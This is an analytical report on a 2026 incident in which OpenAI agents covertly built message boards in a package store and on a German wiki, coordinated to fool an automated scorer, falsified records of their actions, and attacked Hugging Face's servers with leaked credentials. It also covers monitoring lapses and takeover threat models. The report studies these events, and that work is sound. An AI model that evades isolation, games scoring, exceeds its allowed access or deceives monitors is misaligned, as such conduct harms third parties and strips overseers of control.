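The agent that lacked the protein database file left that note on 12 May. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file and might see a message in the store. The next day, a second agent in the same experiment needed the same file. It searched the public web, then tried Hugging Face with an access token that one of the site's users had exposed. Other agents exploring the store soon added notes, and the store became a message board.

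The agents built this board using the shared access they had for installing packages, so they did not have to break into anything. The board soon became useful for more than finding files. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using information from the board. In OpenAI's timeline, agents first explicitly shared a working method on 26 June, so the earlier help was probably less direct. By late June, agents were also exchanging commands, results and login details.

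### The outage of 4 July

On 26 June, agents taking part in ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, took administrator control of the store. They used that control to run commands on the store and posted the results on the board. Unlike training, a test does not change the model, so these agents could draw only on habits they already had and on what they found as they worked.

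A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept using the store heavily until it stopped working late on 4 July.

When responders investigated on 5 July, they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had controlled the store. They took it offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' access. By early on 6 July they were running a rebuilt version, having blocked the weaknesses they knew about, limited what agents could request and removed the shared login from new runs. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within minutes of midnight (UTC) agents had reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw.

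Before the outage, people at OpenAI had noticed the board at least twice. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using it and reaching the internet, and the responders identified the board a month later. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the board or what communication between agents might mean.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI focused its monitoring on agents that wrote code for its own staff and paid less attention to research runs. This monitoring already covered some models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI also says that behaviour of this kind does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. To a security engineer, the outage was a compromised server to be repaired. Someone who trained models might have asked what the agents had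 learned and whether they would do it again on the repaired server.

### How training taught the behaviour

OpenAI trains agents at too large a scale to keep every task working. A service may be down, or a setting may block a file the task requires. An agent that gives up on such a task gets no reward, but one that explores its surroundings occasionally finds a way to finish.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Time may explain part of the difference, since a stuck agent works for longer and has more chances to find the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part the longer they could work.

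Training also rewarded agents for using tools that nobody had meant them to use. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular update time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent searched its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time, and the training system rewarded it. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

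This explains why agents explored the store, but not why they expected to find other agents there. OpenAI attributes that expectation to its official collaboration tool, which lets models delegate work in some training samples. Models that train with the tool learn that other agents can be useful. In rare cases during training, they continued to collaborate through improvised channels when the tool was switched off.

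The messaging often began by accident. An agent would write notes in a shared system as a memory aid, or to test whether the system worked. A later agent would find the notes, infer that other agents were present and start using the system to reach them. This is stigmergy, or coordination through traces left in a shared environment, except that an agent that benefited from a trace could also earn a reward, and training then made the same behaviour more likely.

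OpenAI believes the behavior is linked to the official tool, which is plausible. One of six further cases that OpenAI released in September supports this a little. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI svela 6 casi di agenti AI fuori dalle regole* describes agents that were already working together but could not open one another's local files, so they uploaded the files to public hosting sites, although their instructions required local storage. But language models are also trained on a great deal of text about people who pin notes to shared boards, and might have learned to leave messages without the tool. OpenAI could test this by training one model with the tool and another without it, then giving both the same broken tasks.

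### A flat rate and rising severity

OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model to measure how often agents communicated without permission. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious communication, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

The overall rate of unauthorised messages can stay constant while messages that pass on data become more common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of every 100,000 samples contain an unauthorised message throughout a training run. At first, one of the 50 passes on data and the rest are harmless tests or greetings. By the end, 20 of them pass on data. That is a twentyfold increase, but the count from a monitor that tracks all unauthorised messages would still be 50.

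OpenAI made these measurements itself, after the attack. It searched old chains of thought with improved methods for detecting this type of behaviour, which should have helped it catch cases it had missed. But its staff already knew what the behaviour had led to when they decided what counted as serious. Chains of thought also contain only what a model writes down. If the model wrote about its plans more explicitly as training went on, reviewers would have seen more serious cases even if its behaviour had stayed the same. Outside researchers could test for this by grading a sample of the messages without knowing when in the run each one appeared.

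### The German wiki

While notes were accumulating in the store, agents were also writing on the public internet. The Reuters report *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 4 September) described more than 15,000 edits by AI agents to DseWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers that anyone can edit. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

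Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They and two other researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The number of agents may be quite different, because an agent could use several names and two agents could share one.

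*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the researchers' summary. Their best guess is that OpenAI had assigned the agents timed questions that they could answer by looking things up on the web, and that the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. The agents found a way to write on the wiki anyway, and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

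Ars Technica thought the agents were probably in a test of hacking ability, but the contents of the pages fit the researchers' account better. One page concerned construction wages, and investigators who later looked for similar posts elsewhere searched for questions about cancer rates in Iowa. If the researchers are right, a hard question and a deadline are enough for agents to start building unauthorised channels, even without a hacking task.

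Willison gives the main dates from the researchers' report:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on a different wiki |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and removes them |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice the deletions and make backup pages |
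| 22 June | Activity stops |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on another subject |

The backup pages are the most revealing part because they show agents maintaining the channel as well as using it. One agent warned that a "deletion sweep appears active alphabetically" and told others where to look if its page disappeared. Until then, agents that posted or requested answers might have been concerned only with their own tests. The warning helped keep the board going for later agents, which no task can have required.

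Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* notes that the researchers had only what the agents wrote on the wiki, not their chains of thought, so we should be careful about inferring the agents' motives. An agent might have made a backup because it expected to need the page again itself.

### Who ran the agents

The researchers attributed the edits to OpenAI for several reasons. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a connection, such as OpenAIResearcher. Roughly 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, and OpenAI sometimes uses Azure. Traffic from internet addresses linked to OpenAI also reached the wiki on 21 and 22 June, just before the activity stopped.

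The visits by OpenAI's staff are stronger evidence that the agents were OpenAI's than the account names or the Azure servers, since anyone can choose a name with "OpenAI" in it and many companies rent servers from Azure. A prankster could have imitated the accounts but could hardly have caused OpenAI's staff to visit the site. The sudden stop in activity also makes sense if those staff then shut the agents down.

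Before the report came out, OpenAI said it could not respond to findings it had not seen. The agents had tried to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called this attempted hacking, but OpenAI rejected that description. OpenAI also denied suggestions from some of Reuters' sources that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face.

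Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" on 5 September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that "our agents wrote to several internet sites". The statement confirms that OpenAI ran the agents, but not every detail in the researchers' report. OpenAI did not say when it had found out about the incident.

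The available dates for when OpenAI learned of the episode conflict. Reuters' sources said in early September that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago", but the visits to the wiki point to June. Both could be right if the people who stopped the agents in June did not tell the officials. Something similar happened with the message board in the store, but nobody has shown that it happened here.

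Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki episode. Disclosure might have brought outside pressure to stop testing. But OpenAI's responders already knew about the board in the store on 27 June, and this did not lead them to stop the evaluation. Disclosure would have helped only if it had made the company take such signs more seriously.

The agents probably used other sites besides the wiki. Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (9 September) describes the work of six groups of investigators, who each counted more than ten sites but differed on the total. Von Arx's group counted 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki for a high school class and link shorteners run by two universities. Some investigators matched long strings of text from DseWiki to identical strings elsewhere,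 which is fairly strong evidence. Others relied on similar usernames, which is weaker evidence. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most finds by a separate group of volunteers were only a handful of posts, with no company yet identified.

Satter and Seetharaman describe the behaviour on these sites as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, said that its operator had spent hours cleaning up after the agents and that OpenAI had not contacted him. The operator could delete pages but had no way to stop the agents. OpenAI could stop them, and its intervention in June probably did, but the public learned of the episode from outsiders more than two months later.

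No American law required OpenAI to report the episode, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The EU's AI Act, however, gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with the six further cases.

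### Learning and reconfiguration together

The OpenAI case is the clearest example so far of learning and reconfiguration contributing to each other, because agents left lasting changes in a shared system while training was still changing the model they ran on. In the pricing experiments, programs adapted to one another's prices, but each price lasted only until the next one replaced it. Posts on Moltbook remained, but researchers found little sign that agents learned from them.

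An example with invented numbers shows how the two could combine. Suppose that 1,000 agents receive blocked tasks, that 100 of them look in the store for notes, and that any agent working alone succeeds 2% of the time. If the store is empty, the agents that look earn two of the 20 rewards. That is 10%, the same as their share of the agents, so training does not favour looking. If earlier agents have left notes that raise the success rate of those that look to 10%, the same 100 agents earn 10 of 28 rewards, or 36%. Training then favours looking for notes, and later agents will probably leave more of them.

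In the bank's loan records, the data depended on the model in use. Here they depend on the model $\theta_t$ and also on the notes $n_t$ that earlier agents have left:

$$\mathcal{D}_t = \mathcal{D}(\theta_t, n_t), \qquad n_{t+1} = n_t + \text{new notes}(\theta_t, n_t).$$

To restore the original situation, an operator has to reset both $n$ and $\theta$. Rebuilding the store on 6 July appears to have cleared the old board, which resets $n$, but it did not change $\theta$. Two days later, agents that had trained while the old board existed found another way to leave messages in the rebuilt store and started a new board.

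The evidence is not equally good for every part of the loop.

| Part of the loop | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents change a shared system | Notes in the store and pages on the wiki | Very little |
| The change helps later agents | Information from the board helped agents reach the internet by 26 May | How often it led to a reward |
| Training reinforces the behaviour | OpenAI's review of its training runs | A check by outsiders |
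| The retrained model changes systems further | Agents that had trained during the first board's existence built another | A comparison with agents that had not |

The last part is the weakest, because the new board might have arisen independently of the old one. The agents that built it ran on an unusually persistent model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate, and many had impossible tasks. Those conditions could have been enough to produce the board. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI could train two copies of a model from the same starting point, wiping the shared store after every run for only one of them, and then check which copy looks for other agents.

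OpenAI found that unauthorised communication stayed about as rare during training as before. This also counts against the simplest version of the loop, in which notes lead to more notes and the rate rises. Agents seem instead to have made more serious use of the contact they had. But OpenAI's routine fixes to faulty tasks may have held the rate down.

The wiki grew dramatically, but the cause is unknown. Training may have taught agents to go there, more agents may have received the same kind of question in mid-June, or the growing number of pages may have made the site easier to find. OpenAI had not explained the episode publicly by 9 September. The researchers think the agents ran on a different model from the one behind the Hugging Face attack. If so, the behaviour is less likely to have been a quirk of one model, but the wiki episode can't have been an earlier stage in the training of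 the model behind the attack.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries that agents with their own means of communication will more easily develop goals that their designers did not intend. Nothing on either board by early July requires such goals to explain it. The agents asked for files, answers and access that would help them finish their assigned tasks, and an analyst who knew only that they wanted to score well could have predicted most of their messages. The backup pages come closest to showing a goal of the group's own, because they preserved something useful to all the agents that nobody had told any of them to look after.

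## The OpenAI agent collective that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents built a new message board two days after the company replaced its package store and cleared the old one. Between 8 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. On the earlier board, agents had mostly traded files, answers and ways around their restrictions. In July they also set up joint projects, with coordinators and rules about who could act and when.

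METR gives the most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the attack with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

### A shared obstacle

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden string, called a *flag*, by exploiting one specified flaw in a target program, and its instructions ruled out other methods. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

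Late on 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a message asking others for ideas. It named itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same place. Agents had started another board about five hours earlier, but it never became as popular.

Almost all the tasks discussed on the new board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. So the board attracted agents that were unlikely to pass honestly and had plenty of time to look for another way.

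Agents with different tasks worked together for days because they all expected to face the same automated scorer, and a way to fool it would help them all. Within hours, agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed the scorer would also check the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw.

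The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed on the first night by submitting what they had. They could not easily find this out, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so an agent that passed could not tell the others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

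### How a coordinator arose

On the morning of 9 July, an agent with the same task as the board's founder arrived with a much larger remaining budget. METR calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had part of the agent's name removed. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The new agent decided to delegate and was soon assigning tasks to particular agents.

Most of these assignments served one of three projects: replacing the target programs with easier ones, falsifying the record of how an agent had obtained its flag, and interfering with the scoring. METR believes these projects accounted for most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began.

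While PHASEONE[big] was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Its influence was wider than that share, because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. For example, if a coordinator gives work to ten agents and each of them gives part of it to three more, forty agents are working on the coordinator's plan, though it sent only ten of the forty assignments.

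METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Even at 48%, about half the agents would have received no such work. PHASEONE[big] organised a lot of work, but the group did not depend on it, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. In this respect the board resembled Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, in which the roles matter more than the agents that fill them.

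### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Agents that share a system can easily undo one another's work, as the Claude agents did when they fought over a backend. The agents on the board developed rules to prevent this. An agent could be the *owner* of a shared file or project, post a HOLD to make others wait, or VETO a proposed action.

In one case, a file that several agents depended on disappeared, and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked up what an agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown to give others time to object, and restored the file when nobody did. The owner later returned and thanked it.

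The rules often worked less well. One agent announced a riskier action and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, too little time for anyone to respond. Others ignored holds or overwrote shared files. During the attack, one agent complained that another was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. METR also found open conflicts, so the agents' talk of owners, teams and deadlines may make the board sound more orderly than it was.

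Some practices spread because they solved a problem. As the list of messages grew, agents had trouble finding replies meant for them. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have had the same idea independently, and its mailbox slowly began to receive messages. About eight hours after that, an agent saw the convention in use and copied it for its own mailbox. The spread of mailboxes is weaker evidence of a group preference than the spread of the letter M among Llama agents, because mailboxes improved on what the agents had before, while any letter would have worked equally well in the naming game.

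On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody had intended. Agents responded by adding digital signatures to important messages so readers could check who had written them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. But at least one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

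### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could cause the agent that carried them out to fail its task. For example, an agent might have to disable its own target program to see whether an easier one would replace it. If none did, the agent would almost certainly fail. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents that had little budget left.

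Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already seen the flag the group had worked out and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. The agents called this being "poisoned", and recruiters used it to persuade agents to take part. When an agent called KAM1196A tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, another agent said that KAM1196A could no longer score anyway and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A was reluctant but apparently decided to go ahead.

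An example with invented numbers shows why this argument could persuade an agent that valued other agents' success as well as its own. Suppose a volunteer has a 5% chance of passing its own task, and its experiment has a 10% chance of producing a method that would raise the chances of 300 other agents by 20 percentage points each. The volunteer gives up 0.05 expected passes, and the group gains $0.10 \times 300 \times 0.20 = 6$ expected passes. In reality the gain was probably zero, because the agents had misunderstood the scorer.

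An agent called 49903 put its own task ahead of the group. It proposed a type of experiment whose results would reach the board only after the volunteer's run had ended. Several agents tried it, but 49903 cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its answer because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

Another agent agreed to try restarting its own environment and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned against repeating the test, so the group could learn from the failed experiment without the agent that had run it.

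### The move to Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On 9 July, the board's founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful records and asked whether anyone had login details for the site. The next morning, an agent called 38148c found login details that users had exposed online and shared them with the board. For the rest of the day, agents tried to create accounts and asked for access to private datasets, and a few got access.

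Early on 11 July, 38148c found a flaw that made a Hugging Face server return data it should have kept private. An agent called MARB051 then abandoned its other project, posted an alert and created a place on the board to organise the attack. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. It and another agent, LILY, became leading coordinators and assigned others to different "lanes" of the attack. When JAN183411 asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset, other agents waited for its permission to continue.

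According to OpenAI, the agents went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the production systems that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. None of this gave them what they needed to fool the scorer. PHASEONE[big] had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ExploitGym targets, but it seems to have lost interest when the agents it sent to look found no connection.

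### What the agents wanted and what they knew

METR used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 of the agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the classifications in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records from private datasets | 89 |
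| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting a target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's technical report is partly right that the agents were trying to find solutions online, since 89 of the 100 wanted solutions or records. But METR classified understanding the scorer as the main goal for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main goal for about 30%. Many of the agents already believed that their own task had no solution.

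Only 21 of the 100 gave helping others as a reason, which seems to conflict with the sacrifices described above. An agent may have joined the attack for other reasons and then shared its findings freely once it was on the board. The difference could also come from how the AI classifier interpreted the agents' reasoning.

The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes that it might be unethical. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was allowed. One agent argued that it should continue because the task was impossible and its "peers" were already taking part. OpenAI describes another that paused because it recognised that it should not harm real systems, after which a different agent posted "GO" and gave the paused agent six minutes.

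METR found one agent that refused to take part. It saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets and decided to avoid what it called malicious activity. Another agent kept using stolen access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. The agents were also inconsistent about what they objected to. When one asked permission to send a dataset's owner a polite email requesting access, 38148c vetoed the email as social engineering, even though 38148c had found the flaw that opened up Hugging Face's servers.

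No agent is known to have warned a person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. A few reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

This is a much clearer case of emergent autonomy than the earlier ones. OpenAI had told each agent to pass its own task, but had not asked any agent to find a method for everyone, obey another agent's order to hold or sacrifice its run for the group. It had tried to stop the agents from communicating and had forbidden other routes to the flag. The behaviour also required interaction, since an agent working alone would have had nobody to recruit or obey.

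It is harder to show that the group could do things a single agent could not. METR thinks that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the board's milestones alone. OpenAI could test this by giving one agent the combined budget of several hundred agents and no way to contact others.

The group also partly passes the test of finding another route when people block the first. It replaced the board that OpenAI cleared, but when Hugging Face later revoked its access, some agents waited or reported a dead end.

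### How people regained control

The attack lost most of its strength before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including JAN183411 and the other main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process ended their runs, but does not know which. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

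In the meantime, OpenAI's agents had turned to the company's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator control. This model was trained differently, and its agents did not need to know who had left the material or why. This is stigmergy across two models, so shutting down the agents behind an attack does not remove the advantages they have created for other agents.

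A security alert that day finally led OpenAI to the agents. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they disabled 311 areas of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its own systems, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

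OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. By 23 July, it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. OpenAI could rebuild its own systems and restrict access to the models, but it could not undo the copying of Hugging Face's private code and data, some of which the agents had placed in public repositories.

OpenAI has since restricted its research systems' access to the internet and extended its monitoring of chains of thought to training and evaluation. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The company says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

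OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. There had been an earlier alert on 27 June, when responders found agents using the store as a message board but let the run continue. The rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the monitoring, because it makes stopping the default when nobody yet understands what the agents are doing.

### What the investigators could check

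METR originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all, and the extra time changed their findings. By the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which covered about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90%. Until the third visit, METR thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of a project, not the name of the coordinating agent.

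The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, so its summaries may excuse their behaviour or exaggerate how well they coordinated. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Findings they checked by hand, such as the content of particular messages, are more reliable than estimates such as the 10% of assignments.

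Some of the records may also be false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had made one action look like another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but subtler falsification would have been harder to find. OpenAI's report says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are compatible if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, but neither report says whether they do.

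OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, and it and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report, and it limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had used over 100. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

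METR itself raises the main doubt about its independence. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It says these concerns influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions and says the report notes anything else OpenAI removed that was important to them. The concerns are more likely to have affected the report's tone and emphasis than its basic facts, many of which are embarrassing to OpenAI.

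Others had wanted more openness from the start. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure on OpenAI in the days after its disclosure. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and to release the details for others in the industry to study. The August reports gave outsiders a detailed account, but other researchers would need the transcripts to repeat METR's analysis.

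### An outlier or a warning

OpenAI's technical report calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that diverted other agents from their goals. The evaluations also lacked the safeguards OpenAI gives its customers. In a test created after the attack, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. One passage of the report attributes this result to ChatGPT's setup, while another describes a similar fall with Codex, the company's coding product, and calls the experiments preliminary.

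The numbers give this view some support. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them. But METR studied only agents that had found the board, and over 90% of those active at the height of the attack took part in it. The figures suggest that few agents found the board and that those that did usually joined the attack.

A 100-fold reduction may also be less reassuring for a group than for a single agent. If 2% of 30,000 agents would compromise infrastructure, a 100-fold reduction would cut their number from 600 to six. A single agent started the main board in July. Because it used only the access it needed to install software, OpenAI's test might not count starting the board as compromising infrastructure.

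The combination of causes also looks less rare than it did in August. Agents had already built a board in the store in May, and in September the public learned about the German wiki, where agents coordinated without any apparent hacking task. OpenAI admits that it cannot keep every training task working, and it wants persistent models that can collaborate. The July attack was exceptional in scale, but its causes are likely to recur unless OpenAI changes them. The company calls the attack a "warning shot" in a blog post published on the same day as the technical report.

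Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, draws a more alarming conclusion. She thinks the attack goes more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She worries that another increase of this size in cooperation, ambition and deception could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. If the company handed over more and more of its work to those models, the group might come to control how the company develops AI. In late August 2026, Cotra thought agents would probably be able to sustain a hidden operation within about six months.

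No agreed scale exists for measuring "halfway to takeover", and the later steps depend on people repeatedly failing to notice or respond. The July agents also had a much narrower aim. They often tried to deceive the automated scorer but rarely tried to deceive people, and METR reports no plan to survive beyond the tests. Cotra accepts that they were not trying hard to hide, but argues that they could easily have tried harder if they had been worried about human investigators, and that people might then have had no clear warning.

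The evidence best supports the part of Cotra's argument that says a project could outlast any agent working on it. The founder passed its research to a successor, agents learned from others whose runs had ended, and a different model later used what the group had left behind. The attack does not show that agents wanted to preserve the group for its own sake. OpenAI and Cotra disagree mainly about how easily such a motive could develop from the habit of helping other agents pass their tests.

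### Institutions for populations of agents

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) uses the attack to argue that making each model safe will not be enough. Törnberg, who had earlier questioned the naming-game results, points out that the same population of agents can behave very differently under different rules, so he wants researchers to study the rules as well as the agents. He draws seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to scientific work by AI agents.

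| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Those who benefit from a shared resource contribute to it |
| Accountable authority | Others can examine and appeal against decisions |
| Separate functions | Different bodies make judgements that need different standards |
| Independent judgement | Assessments come from different models and operators |
| Criticism and correction | The group can challenge and revise its conclusions |
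| Human direction | People set the goals and limits, and agents choose the methods |
| Adaptation | People monitor how the rules work and change them |

The message board already had rough versions of some of these. Agents contributed to common projects without trying to live off others' work, and they could veto one another's plans. But they had no human direction, and cooperating well made their attack more effective. This fits Törnberg's distinction between *collective capability*, what a group can do, and *collective alignment*, whether it pursues the goals people have set. Rules that improve a group's capability can make a failure of alignment more dangerous.

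The principle of independent judgement applies particularly well here. Hundreds of agents accepted the same mistaken belief about the scorer, but nearly all of them ran on one model, so their agreement was little evidence that the belief was correct. A more sceptical model might have questioned it, although a group that corrected this mistake would have cheated successfully.

Törnberg's proposals are harder to apply to agents that are not supposed to form a group. OpenAI had a rule that these agents stay isolated, and they broke it. A new institution would need a way to stop agents from setting up their own institutions outside it. Better rules could still remove some of the reasons for doing so. OpenAI describes the hardest tasks as lacking a "safe exit", and some of the few agents that thought of alerting a person saw no way to reach anyone.

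Törnberg proposes giving matched populations of agents the same tasks under different rules and comparing the results. OpenAI could do this with unsolvable tasks on a fully isolated system, by letting agents in one population report a task as impossible and stop without penalty. If far fewer agents in that population looked for other agents, this option would be a simple safeguard. Törnberg has not yet published results from such experiments. His working example is MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that he discloses he designed and runs.

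## AI systems that help build their successors

OpenAI had tried to keep the agents behind the July attack apart. But AI laboratories also deliberately give agents a growing share of their research, including some of the work of building new models. Researchers often use the term *recursive self-improvement* for AI systems designing and developing their own successors without human help. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that its systems can do this yet.

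Autonomy that a laboratory grants is not emergent, but the laboratory may still lose more control than it meant to give up, for example if agents produce more work than its staff can check.

### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs by repeatedly changing and testing them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better ones. An *evaluator*, which the user normally supplies, then scores the new versions, and the best ones become material for later rounds.

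Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve Google's own systems. It reported that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve itself ran on Gemini models, this was a feedback loop, though a small one.

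The user decides what counts as a better program, which can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar process to an agent's own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

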